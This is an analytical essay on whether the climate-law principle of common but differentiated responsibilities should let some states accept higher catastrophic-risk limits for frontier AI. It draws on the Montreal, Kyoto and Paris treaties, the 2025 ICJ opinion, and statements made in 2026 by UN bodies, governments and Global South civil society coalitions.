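# Common but differentiated responsibilities applied to frontier AI risk limits

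## Risk limits for frontier AI and who would be bound by them

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. A few companies build them, and a system that counted as frontier two years ago may be ordinary today. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), a study for the World Internet Conference, uses a somewhat wider definition that includes leading specialised models, along with the software agents and robots that run on frontier models. It sets no threshold of size or computing power, because the boundary shifts as the technology does. This definition works well enough as a description but is awkward for law, since a developer needs to know in advance whether a rule applies to its next system.

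Catastrophic risk is the chance of harm on a vast scale, for example if someone used an AI system to engineer a pandemic or if people lost control of a system that acts on its own. The United Nations' scientific panel on AI, which supplies all governments with the same evidence, warned in June 2026 that AI could "cause catastrophic harm, either on its own or due to malicious users", according to UNRIC's *From AI to ‘killer robots’*. The likelihood of such harm is very uncertain. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh find that criminal misuse, false information and failures in critical systems already do real damage, while researchers still poorly understand what would trigger a catastrophe. There is no record of past AI catastrophes from which to estimate the risk, the way insurers use millions of past crashes to estimate the risk of a car crash.

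### Tolerance and limit

A risk tolerance is the level of risk that a state or a population is willing to accept for the benefits it expects. A risk limit, or ceiling, is the highest level of catastrophic risk that a rule permits. Some drivers would accept the risk of driving at 160 kilometres an hour on a motorway where the limit is 120. The law still gives them the same limit as more cautious drivers, partly because speeding endangers other people on the road. So even if the people of one country would accept more risk from AI than the people of another, that difference alone does not show that the rule should allow them more.

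Lawmakers could write a limit as a yearly probability. For example, a treaty could forbid any developer to run systems with more than a 1-in-100,000 chance per year of causing a million deaths (an invented figure). Lawmakers would also have to decide whose risk the limit counts. If ten developers are each exactly at that limit, and their risks are independent, the world faces about a 1-in-10,000 chance of such a disaster every year, or roughly 1 in 200 over fifty years. With a hundred developers, the fifty-year chance is nearly 5 percent, even though all of them obey the rule. A treaty could instead set a total for the whole world, called a risk budget, and divide it into shares.

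The other way to write a limit is to name a capability that no system may reach or no one may release. In September 2025 a group of scientists and public figures published an open letter asking for an international agreement on "clear and verifiable red lines". The signatories included the physics Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, the OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba and the former Irish president Mary Robinson, according to Semafor. The campaign endorsed no particular red line but offered examples. One, reported by CoinGeek, would prohibit the uncontrolled release of AI agents that can carry out cyberattacks and disrupt critical infrastructure.

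A capability limit is easier to check than a numerical limit on risk. Testers can give a system the relevant task under controlled conditions and see how far it gets, whereas a claim that the yearly risk is 1 in 100,000 rests on a series of estimates, each of which experts may dispute. But whoever sets a capability limit has still judged, at least roughly, that the risk beyond it is too high.

A more permissive limit for some states would look different depending on whether the limit is set as a probability or a capability. A probability limit would be a larger number for those states, such as 1 in 10,000 where another state has 1 in 100,000. With a capability limit, developers in one country could build or release a kind of system that the rule forbids everywhere else. The second sounds much more alarming, although both might allow the same level of risk.

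### Who sets limits now, and where the developers are

No international agreement sets a maximum level of risk for frontier AI, and developers write their own rules. According to CoinGeek, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework already put certain red lines into practice. Each company can revise its document when it chooses, and foreign governments have no say in it.

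A few governments also act, and the United States has shown how much one can do alone. Fortune (2026) reported that in the early summer of 2026 the Trump administration restricted some frontier models and selectively released others, with few published rules. Anthropic had to suspend two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for several weeks to comply with export controls. In September, President Trump brought together leading executives, who signed an agreement that relies mainly on self-regulation, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026).

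Limits on frontier AI already differ from company to company and from state to state. These differences follow from where developers happen to be based, not from wealth or need.

A host state is a state on whose territory, or under whose law, developers build frontier AI. According to Semafor, only two of the 193 United Nations members, the United States and China, are behind the most powerful models. Including the next tier of developers, such as Mistral AI in France and Cohere in Canada, adds a few more host states, but the number is very small under any reasonable definition. The incumbents are the developers that already have the most capable systems, together with their host states.

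The inputs to frontier AI are about as unequally distributed as the results. In July 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres told a conference in Shanghai that a small number of countries and companies hold most of the computing power, technical expertise and investment, and that a third of humanity is still offline (Global Issues, *Guterres*, 2026). A country where many people lack internet access is far from being able to train a frontier model.

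The means of supervising AI are also scarce, even in richer countries. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh used 22 indicators to examine public information on how well 24 countries had prepared to govern frontier AI as of 31 August 2026. Most did fairly well on institutions and organisation but worse on technical evaluation, verification and accountability. Fewer than 30 percent had reasonably stable arrangements for restricting what a deployed system may do, or for reporting incidents and near misses. The study does not rank the countries, and its sample was not meant to represent the world. Its findings matter for any risk limit because a government that cannot evaluate a system cannot tell whether the system exceeds the limit.

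A worldwide risk ceiling would formally bind every state that joined it, but in 2026 it would in practice restrain developers in two countries. For a state without a frontier developer, the ceiling would restrict only what it might host later. Its immediate effect for that state would be to limit the risk from AI developed abroad.

### Where the talks stand

The first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. The General Assembly had created it as a forum where governments and others could discuss cooperation and compare practices. GDN Online reported that the organisers did not intend it to produce a treaty. Secretary-General Guterres told the delegates that an experiment was under way on their societies "without a plan and without consent" (*Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*).

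According to *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026), the scientific panel released its preliminary report at the meeting, and Guterres announced several initiatives. Two of them, a Global Fund for AI and a network for building AI capacity, directly concern poorer countries. Civil society coalitions brought demands on behalf of developing countries but had only limited opportunities to engage with governments directly, according to their joint account, the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026). A second Dialogue is to follow.

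*A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) is a joint appeal published on 21 September by the leaders or foreign ministers of 20 countries and the President of the European Commission. They asked companies for mandatory testing before deployment and for independent evaluation. They also asked UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". This wording suggests capability limits, but the signatories did not specify which capabilities they meant or what states should do after convening. Kenya and South Africa signed, but the United States and China are not among the signatories. The leaders also wanted stronger oversight "without widening the gap between countries in access to the benefits of AI", a condition that is easier to endorse before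 any limit takes effect.

Governments and companies agreed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November at a meeting hosted by President Macron of France. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral AI. The declaration remains open to others. A day later, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) listed nine governments, adding Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, and nine companies, omitting the Japanese firm Sakana AI. Sierra Leone is the only one of the nine countries that the UN classes as least developed.

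The absences from the Paris Call matter more. Neither of the two main host states, the United States and China, signed it, although the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*). Two of the leading American developers signed, but Google and Meta did not.

The declaration's signatories promised a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. They agreed to publish the non-sensitive results of evaluations in a standard format, so that others can compare them. The developers undertook to build mechanisms for shutting down their models, including during training and internal use, and to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". Stanciuc points out that the declaration contains no shared risk limits, and the French safety group CeSIA complained that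 it is too weak. The signatories committed to follow the safety standards that "competent national authorities" establish or recognise, so each state can be as strict or as lenient as it likes. A common way of measuring risk is still worth having, because states could hardly agree on limits, equal or unequal, while each measures something different.

Two weeks later, Barbados and the UN co-hosted a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown. At the General Assembly's high-level week in September, 135 leaders had raised concerns about AI, up from three in 2017, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). At the close of the summit, on 23 November, Guterres called on member states to develop, within a year, a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, with independent and credible oversight. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for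 multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) also reports the view of the Barbadian prime minister, Mia Mottley, that every country should have the chance to build, test and use AI on its own terms. Mottley added that participants had urged support for an international initiative to keep frontier AI under human control. A country far from the frontier can easily hold both positions, but if it ever came close, such an initiative might impose conditions it had not chosen.

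Guterres was a little more specific the next day, when he told the Security Council that cooperation meant "agreeing on common baselines for frontier AI systems", along with common methods to evaluate and verify risks, as Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports. A baseline ordinarily means a minimum, so states could demand more safety but not accept less. That would seem to rule out a more permissive limit for any state, but Guterres did not address the question, and the word alone does not establish his position. He leaves office at the end of December, as allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) notes, so the question and the one-year deadline will pass to his successor.

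### A different limit or a different burden

If governments negotiate a limit on frontier AI risk, poorer states have a precedent in climate law for asking for different treatment. Under the principle of common but differentiated responsibilities (CBDR), all states share a duty, but what each must do depends on its contribution to the problem and its means. Applied to frontier AI, the principle could lead to either of two quite different rules.

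A differentiated limit permits some states a higher level of risk than others. Developers in a rich state might have to keep the yearly chance of catastrophe below 1 in 100,000, while developers in a poor state could go up to 1 in 10,000. A differentiated burden keeps one limit for all states but gives them different duties, deadlines or costs in meeting it. The limit would then be 1 in 100,000 in both states, but the rich one might pay for the poor one's evaluators, or the poor one might have longer to set up its inspections.

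People who call for "differentiation" in AI rules do not always say whether they mean differentiated limits or differentiated burdens. If developers in the poor state use the extra room under a differentiated limit, total global risk goes up. A differentiated burden need not raise total risk, but later deadlines can, because a state that has ten extra years to comply with a ceiling has a higher ceiling for those ten years.

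## Common but differentiated responsibilities in environmental law

Governments agreed on the principle at the Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro in June 1992. It is Principle 7 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992), a non-binding list of 27 principles that 178 states adopted, according to the United Nations. Under Principle 7, all states must cooperate to protect the Earth's ecosystem, but their responsibilities differ because they have made "different contributions to global environmental degradation". The developed countries also acknowledged a particular responsibility because of the pressure their societies place on the environment and "the technologies and financial resources they command".

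At the same summit, governments signed the *United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change*, which put the principle into a binding treaty. Under Article 3(1), the parties should protect the climate in accordance with their "common but differentiated responsibilities and respective capabilities", and developed countries should therefore take the lead. Neither text contains a formula for how much more one state owes than another, and that omission probably helped so many governments to agree.

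Christopher Stone, an American legal scholar, complained in *Common But Differentiated Responsibilities in International Law* (2004) that the word "differentiated" is of little help because every agreement differentiates in some way. Even a fishing treaty that gives Norway and Iceland different quotas does so. He also called the principle "neither universal nor self-evident". Stone is right that the phrase alone settles very little. To learn from a treaty that applies the principle, we need to know what the treaty varies from state to state and on what grounds.

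### Contribution and capability

Principle 7 contains two grounds for asking more of some states. The first is contribution, meaning that states that did more to cause the problem should do more to solve it. Similarly, a man who floods the flat below his should pay for the repairs even if his other neighbours are richer. The second is capability, meaning that states with more money and technology should do more, whoever caused the problem. If a passenger collapses on a train, for example, a doctor in the carriage should help even though she did nothing to cause the emergency.

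In 1992, contribution and capability mostly pointed to the same states, since the countries that had burned the most coal and oil had generally grown rich in the process. But some states rank high on only one. Ukraine was a centre of Soviet coal mining and steelmaking, so its past emissions are large, yet it is one of the poorest countries in Europe. Singapore is one of the richest countries in the world, but has produced a tiny share of global emissions over time. Ukraine would therefore owe more than Singapore if duties were based on contribution, but less if they were based on capability. The climate convention included Ukraine, but not Singapore, in its list of states with extra duties.

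Contribution also depends on when one starts counting. About 58 percent of all human greenhouse gas emissions up to 2019 came before 1990, according to figures from the UN's climate science panel quoted in the International Court of Justice's 2025 opinion on climate change. Some people would count only from 1990, the year of the panel's first report, on the ground that earlier emitters did not know their emissions were harmful. Excluding the earlier emissions would remove much of the responsibility of Europe and North America.

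The philosopher Henry Shue answered this objection in *Global Environment and International Inequality* (1999), arguing that it confuses responsibility with punishment. It would be unfair to punish people for harm they could not foresee, but it may still be fair to ask them to pay for it, especially if they kept the benefits. Shue also argued that those with the most should pay the most and that nobody should have to give up the minimum needed for a decent life. He concluded that all three arguments support having the wealthy industrial states bear the initial costs. He did not argue that poorer states should be free to accept a more dangerous climate on everyone's behalf.

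The two grounds also change differently over time. As a state grows richer, its capability increases and others can reasonably expect more of it. It remains responsible for its past emissions even if it later becomes poor.

### The Montreal Protocol

Governments treated states differently before they had a name for the practice. In the 1987 Montreal Protocol, they agreed to phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, which shields life on Earth from ultraviolet radiation. The best known were CFCs, then common in refrigerators and spray cans.

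The current text of *Article 5*, published by the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), sets out the special rules for developing countries. To qualify, a state had to be a developing country and consume less than 0.3 kilograms of the main CFCs and halons per person per year, with each chemical weighted by how much ozone it destroys. It could then delay compliance by ten years "to meet its basic domestic needs". A developing country that was already a heavy user did not qualify, and neither did a rich country that used very little.

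During the delay, these states still could not exceed 0.3 kilograms per person a year, so a country of 50 million people could use at most 15,000 tonnes annually. When the cuts began, each state had to measure them from its average consumption in 1995–1997 or from 0.3 kilograms per person, whichever was lower. A country that had averaged 0.1 kilograms per person therefore had to cut from that level.

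The final limit on CFCs was zero for every state, apart from a few essential uses. Rich states reached it in 1996, and developing states had until 2010. The schedule for HCFCs, which replaced CFCs in many products and do less damage to ozone, follows the same pattern. Developing states had to freeze their consumption in 2013, cut it by 10 percent in 2015 and by 67.5 percent in 2025, and must reach zero in 2030, except that until 2040 they may use an average of up to 2.5 percent of the starting level, mainly to service existing equipment. Rich states had to stop in 2020, with a smaller allowance for servicing.

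HFCs are a partial exception. They do not harm the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases, and governments added them to the protocol in the Kigali Amendment of 2016. According to the UK Government's *Kigali Amendment* (2024), the general limits began in 2019. Rich states must reach 15 percent of their baseline by 2036. Most developing states started in 2024 and must reach 20 percent by 2045. A second group, which includes India and several Gulf states, may start in 2028 and must reach 15 percent by 2047. There is also an exemption for very hot countries. No state has to reach zero, and each percentage applies to a state's own baseline, so the final limits will differ permanently. Negotiators could accept this because the differences are small and because HFC emissions anywhere add to a single total, which the schedules together reduce.

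Funding for developing countries made the ozone agreement possible. In an earlier wording of UNEP's *Article 5*, the parties undertook only to "facilitate" subsidies, aid and credits for these countries. There was no fund, and China and India did not join. In 1990, governments meeting in London created the Multilateral Fund, through which rich states pay the extra costs that developing states face in replacing ozone-depleting chemicals, such as the cost of refitting a refrigerator factory. China joined the agreement in 1991 and India in 1992. The fund had at most $240 million for its first three years. Governments agreed on $965 million for 2024–2026, and total contributions since 1991 exceed $4 billion.

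The current Article 5 gives developing states some leverage over donors. Developing states' compliance "will depend upon the effective implementation of the financial co-operation" and on the transfer of technology. If the help is inadequate, a developing state that has taken all practicable steps can notify the secretariat that it cannot comply. The other parties cannot then start non-compliance proceedings against it until they have met to decide what to do.

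The arrangement mostly worked. Developing states ended nearly all their use of CFCs by the 2010 deadline, and every member of the United Nations has joined the treaty. There was at least one serious lapse. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one CFC were rising again, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell after the source became public. The treaty's success was not due to the fund alone. It also helped that few companies made the chemicals and that substitutes soon became affordable. But two of the largest developing countries joined only after the fund was created, which suggests that a ten-year delay alone was not enough for them.

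### Kyoto's list and the dispute over it

The climate convention required all parties to report their emissions and adopt national programmes, and it gave further duties to states it listed by name. The developed and former communist states in Annex I had to take the lead in limiting emissions, and a smaller group in Annex II also had to help developing states with money and technology.

Five years later, governments set numerical targets for the first of these extra duties. Under Article 3 in the Centre for International Law's *1997 Kyoto Protocol to the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change* (1997), an unofficial text of the treaty, the Annex I states had to cut their combined emissions to at least 5 percent below the 1990 level in the years 2008 to 2012. Each state's allowance was its 1990 emissions multiplied by its own target percentage, then by five for the five years.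 A state that emitted 100 million tonnes in 1990 and had a target of 92 percent could emit 460 million tonnes over the period. Former communist states could choose a base year other than 1990, which gave some relief to countries in Ukraine's position.

Developing states had no such allowance, and hence no cap. If one listed state bought part of another's allowance, the buyer could emit more and the seller less, so their combined allowance stayed the same. A listed state could also buy credits for emission cuts in a developing country. These credits increased the buyer's allowance without a matching deduction, because the developing country had no allowance to deduct them from.

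The main criticism of Kyoto is that a fixed list exempted countries whose emissions were growing fast. In July 1997, before the final negotiations, the US Senate voted 95 to 0 against joining any agreement that set limits for rich states without setting commitments for developing ones. The United States never ratified the protocol. China overtook the United States as the largest emitter of carbon dioxide around 2006 and still had no target. The 36 developed countries in the first round reduced their emissions, yet global emissions rose by 32 percent between 1990 and 2010, according to Surf Wiki, an online encyclopaedia.

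Lavanya Rajamani, a scholar of international law, described both sides in a 2000 article on the principle. Critics in the United States said that developing countries would gain an unfair economic advantage, and that a treaty could not work without them. Developing countries replied that their emissions were necessary for survival, whereas those of the rich were luxuries. Shue had drawn a similar distinction in *Subsistence Emissions and Luxury Emissions* (1993), between asking people to drive less and asking them to go without cooking fuel.

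Another reply is that the growth of developing countries' emissions was foreseeable. The governments that wrote the convention stated in its preamble that these countries' share of emissions would grow "to meet their social and development needs". On this view, Kyoto was a first step, and rich countries were to act first because they had caused most of the problem and could afford to.

I think this reply defends the principle better than it defends the list. A person in a village without electricity has a strong claim to emit more, but that does not explain why Singapore or Qatar should have had no target. A state could leave the developing side only if the parties amended the list or it volunteered, and it had little reason to volunteer. Montreal's threshold of 0.3 kilograms was at least based on something measurable. By 2012 Todd Stern, the chief US climate negotiator, was calling for the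 two fixed categories to be replaced with a continuum on which every state acts according to its circumstances.

### Paris and the temperature goal

The Paris Agreement of 2015 came fairly close to what Stern wanted. Every party must submit a climate plan, called a nationally determined contribution, every five years. Each state writes its own plan, but each new plan must go further than the last and reflect the state's "highest possible ambition". Developed countries should make absolute emissions cuts across their whole economies, while the agreement encourages developing countries to move toward such targets over time. Developed countries must also provide finance, although whether they have provided enough is disputed.

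The negotiators kept the principle of common but differentiated responsibilities and added the words "in the light of different national circumstances". The International Court of Justice later explained that this addition does not change the core of the principle, but recognises that a state's status as developed or developing can change, depending on its current situation.

The parties' plans vary, but they share the goal of holding global warming to well below 2°C above pre-industrial levels and pursuing efforts to limit it to 1.5°C. No clause sets different temperature goals for rich and poor states, and the Court described the aim as addressed to "all parties as a whole".

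A clause setting different temperature goals for different states would be absurd, because the world has only one average temperature. Since negotiators never had that option, the single goal doesn't show that they rejected different goals on moral grounds. But states did disagree about what the number should be, and they had to settle on one that would apply to all of them, whether they wanted more warming or less.

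Developing countries pushed hardest for a stricter warming limit. The Alliance of Small Island States, a negotiating group founded in 1990, campaigned for 1.5°C under the slogan "1.5 to stay alive". At the Copenhagen summit in 2009, the large emitters settled on 2°C, and the delegate of Tuvalu, a country whose highest point is only a few metres above the sea, refused to accept the deal. By the Paris summit in 2015, the islands had won the support of more than 100 countries, most of them developing, but the Paris Agreement still included 1.5°C only as something to pursue. The goal gained weight after 2015. The parties resolved in Glasgow in 2021 to pursue it, and the Court now considers it their "agreed primary temperature goal". The Court also noted that even 1.5°C of warming is not safe, according to IISD's *ICJ Sets Legal Benchmark for Climate Action*.

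The campaign is good evidence that poorer states do not always want looser limits. Small islands gain little from the world's emissions and could lose their territory, so a low tolerance makes sense for them. Saudi Arabia, which the convention also treats as a developing country, earns a great deal from oil and resisted the stricter goal. Income alone would not have predicted the position of either the islands or Saudi Arabia.

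### What each treaty varied

In all of these treaties governments shared one environmental goal and varied what each state had to do to reach it.

| Treaty | Goal for all parties | What varied between states |
|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol | Protect the ozone layer | Deadlines, interim caps and payments; for HFCs, also the final amount |
| Climate convention | Prevent dangerous interference with the climate | Duties to lead on emission cuts and to pay |
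| Kyoto Protocol | The convention's goal | Emission caps, for listed states only |
| Paris Agreement | Limit warming, primarily to 1.5°C | The content of national plans, and duties to provide finance |

Rajamani's *Differential Treatment in International Environmental Law* (2006) draws a related distinction between provisions that give states different central obligations, such as Kyoto's targets, and provisions that make the same obligations easier to carry out, such as Montreal's ten-year delay. Another class provides money and technology. In her terms, Kyoto went further than Montreal because it exempted developing states from the central obligation.

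The Kyoto Protocol gives supporters of a differentiated AI risk limit a fair argument, because it limited emissions for some states and not for others. Since climate law let India emit without a cap, they can argue that an AI treaty could let India accept a higher risk.

A tonne of carbon dioxide does almost no harm alone; the harm depends on total emissions. One state can therefore emit more without breaching a shared temperature goal, provided that others emit less. The closest equivalent in AI would be a larger share of a fixed risk budget, rather than a higher limit that adds to the world's total risk. The Kyoto Protocol did not guarantee that total emissions would stay within a common goal, since states without caps could emit as much as they liked. It is a precedent for different allowances, but also a warning that a common goal can fail when some allowances have no upper bound.

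### The 2025 opinion

The International Court of Justice, the United Nations' main court, examined the principle in its advisory opinion of 23 July 2025 on states' duties regarding climate change. According to the American Society of International Law, this was only the fifth unanimous advisory opinion in the Court's nearly 80 years. Advisory opinions do not bind states, but they strongly influence later cases and negotiations.

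The International Court of Justice described the principle as reflecting "the need to distribute equitably the burdens of the obligations" on climate change, based on states' past and current contributions and their capabilities. The judges found that the principle creates no new duties but guides how courts and governments interpret existing ones, including in environmental treaties that do not mention it. They did not consider the idea that the polluter should pay part of the applicable law, partly because none of the climate treaties contains it. A state's past emissions can therefore affect how much others may expect of it, but the opinion does not automatically require it to pay for them.

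Much of the opinion concerns due diligence, the duty to make every reasonable effort to prevent harm. A state must use "all the means at its disposal", and some states have far more means than others, so developed states must meet a more demanding standard. The standard also rises for any state as it grows richer. If a state lacks the resources to obtain scientific information and act on it properly, its failure to take preventive measures may not count as a lack of diligence.

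The Court also expects more of a state when the possible harm is more probable and serious. A poor country whose activities create a grave danger for others would therefore get some allowance for its poverty but face a stricter standard because of the danger. The judges gave no formula for combining the two factors, but they stated that limited means "cannot justify undue delay or a general exemption" from due diligence.

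The Court also applied the principle to states' national plans under the Paris Agreement. Judges assessing a plan should take account of the state's past emissions, development and circumstances, but all the plans together must be capable of achieving the temperature goal. If poorer states promise less, richer ones have to promise enough to make up the difference.

### Different standards and harm to others

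The clearest support for different standards is Principle 11 of the Rio Declaration, under which environmental standards should reflect the "environmental and developmental context". It adds that some countries' standards may impose unwarranted costs on others, especially developing ones. A developing country could reasonably rely on this to permit more smoke from its brick kilns than Switzerland would allow, since its own citizens breathe most of the smoke and also get the bricks and the jobs.

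Under Principle 2 of the same declaration, states may pursue their own environmental and developmental policies, but they must ensure that activities under their control do not damage the environment of other states. If smoke from a poor country drifts across the border, its neighbours still have a complaint. Under the Court's reasoning, the country's poverty affects, at most, how much it must do about the smoke.

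Rajamani suggested limits on differential treatment that fit these texts well. In her view, it should respond to relevant differences between states, end when those differences end, and not undermine the treaty's purpose. A ten-year delay for countries that use few CFCs easily meets these limits, since the ozone layer can recover even if a few small users stop later. A permanent exemption for the fastest-growing user would break them, even if that user was poor when the treaty began.

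## What those who apply the principle to AI ask for

People who want AI governance to treat poorer states differently might want any of four things. The first is a laxer limit for some states. The second is a lighter duty under a common limit, so that some states or companies do less to show that they are within it, or have longer to comply. The third is funding and access to computing power and technology. The fourth is a voice in writing the rules. None of these demands implies the others. For example, a country can ask for a seat on the committee that sets aircraft safety standards without asking for laxer standards for its own planes.

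### The civil society coalitions

The Global Digital Justice Forum makes the most direct appeal to CBDR in *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), its written submission of 7 May to the organisers of the Geneva meeting. CADE, a project on civil society and digital policy, reports that the Forum describes itself as a coalition of 45 civil society organisations from the Global South, a loose name for developing countries. When the organisers asked what would make the Dialogue a success, the Forum's first answer was that governments should recognise CBDR as a "ground norm" for international AI governance.

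The Forum's reasons differ from those in the climate treaties. It bases the principle on solidarity and on the need to redress "extractivism" in the digital economy, by which it means that powerful companies take data, labour and minerals from poorer countries and keep most of the gains. This resembles the contribution argument in climate law, but the damage here is past exploitation, not the danger of a future catastrophe. The argument therefore supports payments to poorer countries much better than it supports a higher risk limit for them, because being owed compensation does not entitle a country to endanger others.

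The Forum also asks for payments. It wants an international public fund to build AI capabilities in the Global South through a "CERN for AI", named after the European particle physics laboratory. This would be a network of research centres with a central hub. The Forum argues that the money should be public because private investors avoid projects with high risks and low returns, such as basic infrastructure in poor countries.

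The Forum is stricter on safety than most governments. It wants binding standards instead of voluntary commitments, mandatory risk assessments before anyone uses a high-risk system, and audits afterwards. It also wants the precautionary approach as the baseline for developing and deploying AI. Under Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, governments facing a threat of serious or irreversible damage should not wait for full scientific certainty before taking cost-effective measures. Under the same principle, states should apply this approach "according to their capabilities". A poor state could reasonably cite those words to justify doing less testing than a rich one, but they hardly entitle it to take greater risks.

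However, the Forum's submission also says innovation choices should remain rooted in "the full sovereignty of all nations and peoples", which a government could quote against any ceiling that outsiders try to impose. The Forum also complains that debates about AI risk lack "binding global baselines" for assessing technology, so it evidently does not think sovereignty rules out common standards.

On 3 July the Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance, a network of 26 organisations from Africa, Asia and Latin America, published five demands in their *Joint statement issued by the Global Digital Justice Forum* (2026). One is that governments apply CBDR in international AI cooperation. They explain this demand in the full text, which CIPESA (2026), an African member of the Alliance, also published. The coalitions argue that rules on trade, tax and intellectual property transfer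 wealth from South to North and so hold back digital infrastructure and skills in developing countries. As a remedy, they want "global commitments to underwrite" locally led AI infrastructure and models in the South. Their explanation of CBDR does not mention how dangerous a system may be.

Elsewhere in the statement, the two coalitions call for the precautionary principle and for a global moratorium on selling or using AI systems that pose a high risk to human rights, such as remote biometric recognition, spyware and autonomous weapons. The moratorium would apply equally to rich and poor countries. The coalitions' objection to a "one-size-fits-all" policy concerns cross-border data flows. They also ask for a globally agreed "minimum floor", which would cover decent work, diverse knowledge and economies, and the health of the planet, rather than the safety of frontier models.

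The two statements are good evidence of what the coalitions want from CBDR, but weaker evidence of how the coalitions would respond to a specific ceiling on catastrophic risk, because they are mostly about harms that people in developing countries already suffer. They represent at most 71 organisations and no governments.

Applying CBDR to AI's carbon emissions would be a different matter. The coalitions complain that the South supplies land, energy and water for an industry that others control, and someone could reasonably argue that the countries with the most data centres should be the first to cut the resulting emissions or pay for them. That would be ordinary climate law applied to a new industry. It would not settle the limit on catastrophic risk, because a data centre that burns a given amount of gas warms the planet equally whether it runs a harmless translation program or a system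 that could help someone engineer a pandemic.

### What governments have asked for

Developing countries' governments have mostly expressed similar ideas without naming the principle. The Group of 77, their largest negotiating group, has more than 130 members, including India, and often speaks jointly with China. In its *Statement on Behalf of the Group of 77 and China* (2026), delivered in New York on 13 January, the group said that discussions of AI governance must fully consider "the needs, priorities and capacities of developing countries". It also asked for finance, training and technology transfer, particularly from developed countries. This position is close to the capability argument for CBDR. The G77 has defended CBDR in climate talks for decades, so its diplomats knew the phrase, but a short statement at informal consultations does not show why they left it out.

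The South Centre, an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries in Geneva, does not name common but differentiated responsibilities (CBDR). The requests in its *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) include money from the proposed Global Fund on AI, mandatory sharing of knowledge and technology, and a substantive part in setting "AI standards, safety approaches and evaluation frameworks". UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, has borrowed an institution from climate policy rather than the principle. Its *Technology and Innovation Report 2025* (2025) proposes an AI hub modelled on the UN centre that helps developing countries obtain climate technology.

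The South Centre also wants "interoperability, not uniformity" in AI regulation, with room for each country to try approaches that suit local conditions. Interoperability means that different systems can work together, as when France and Japan set different driving tests but have ways of recognising each other's licences. The South Centre's *Inputs to the Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), prepared before the meeting, also asks for "common baselines for governing AI", especially on safety and trust. The two requests are compatible if countries regulate in different ways above a shared minimum. Without that minimum, the request for flexibility could amount to a request for laxer limits, since countries could choose weak rules. The South Centre did not specify whether the minimum should cover catastrophic risk.

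In July 2025 the leaders of BRICS, a group that includes Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa, issued a statement on AI in Rio de Janeiro. It opens with an idea similar to the principle, though not the principle itself. The leaders wanted global governance to reduce risks and address the needs of all countries, especially those of the Global South, while respecting sovereignty and operating under "national regulatory frameworks". If those frameworks were the final authority, either India or France could choose the higher risk limit. The statement would then support leaving limits to each state, with no special allowance for poorer ones.

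The BRICS leaders also called for open-source AI and worldwide sharing of technology (Cardoso, 2025, *BRICS calls for open source for technology in a statement on AI*). This demand for access can also affect risk, because once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, anyone with suitable computers can run and modify it. If a treaty prohibited the release of models that can help design a pandemic, a right to share every model openly would be an exception to the treaty. The usual reasons for open-source AI don't require such an exception. The South Centre, for instance, wants open models so that countries can adapt them to their own languages and conditions, and a model can be very good at Amharic without being good at virology.

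#### China and India

The Chinese government calls for global collaboration on AI that brings all countries equal rights, equal opportunities and shared benefits, according to *Southern civil society groups call for fair AI governance* (Lean, 2026). *BRICS statement on global AI governance mirrors China's initiative* (Trivium China, 2025) finds the same ideas in the Rio statement, including respect for every country's right to develop AI. That right does not extend to developing it dangerously.

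Equal rights also differ from CBDR, which assigns unequal duties. Climate law treats China as a developing country, but China is one of the two main host states for frontier AI. If governments based duties on AI capability, China would have heavier duties than almost any other country, so it may have little reason to promote CBDR for AI.

India has less to lose from CBDR, and it fought hard for the principle in climate talks. In February 2026 it hosted the AI Impact Summit, the first in a series of international AI summits to be held in the Global South. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American research institute, the hosts gave priority to questions that the earlier, safety-oriented summits had not, such as who controls the resources needed to develop AI and how governance can serve developing nations. In the Government of India's *Global South Calls for Collective Action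 to Shape AI Safety and Standards*, an account of one session, the aim is for developing economies to shape safety standards together rather than "remain rule-takers". The summit's declaration and the separate company commitments on frontier AI are not binding. According to CPPR's *India AI Summit*, a commentary from an Indian think tank, 91 countries and international organisations endorsed the declaration, and 13 leading AI companies endorsed the commitments.

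### Lighter duties

The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) contains the plainest proposal for lighter duties. Zeng Yi and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who also wrote the 2026 study of how well 24 countries had prepared, led the work. The conference is based in Beijing and most contributors came from Chinese companies and institutes, but the proposal is not an official Chinese position.

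The contributors complain that developing countries bear heavy compliance costs but have little influence over decisions. They want obligations to depend on a country's development, technological capacity and "governance foundation", roughly the strength of its existing institutions. They cite two precedents, CBDR in the climate convention and the special treatment of developing countries in world trade law, which often gives those countries longer to comply.

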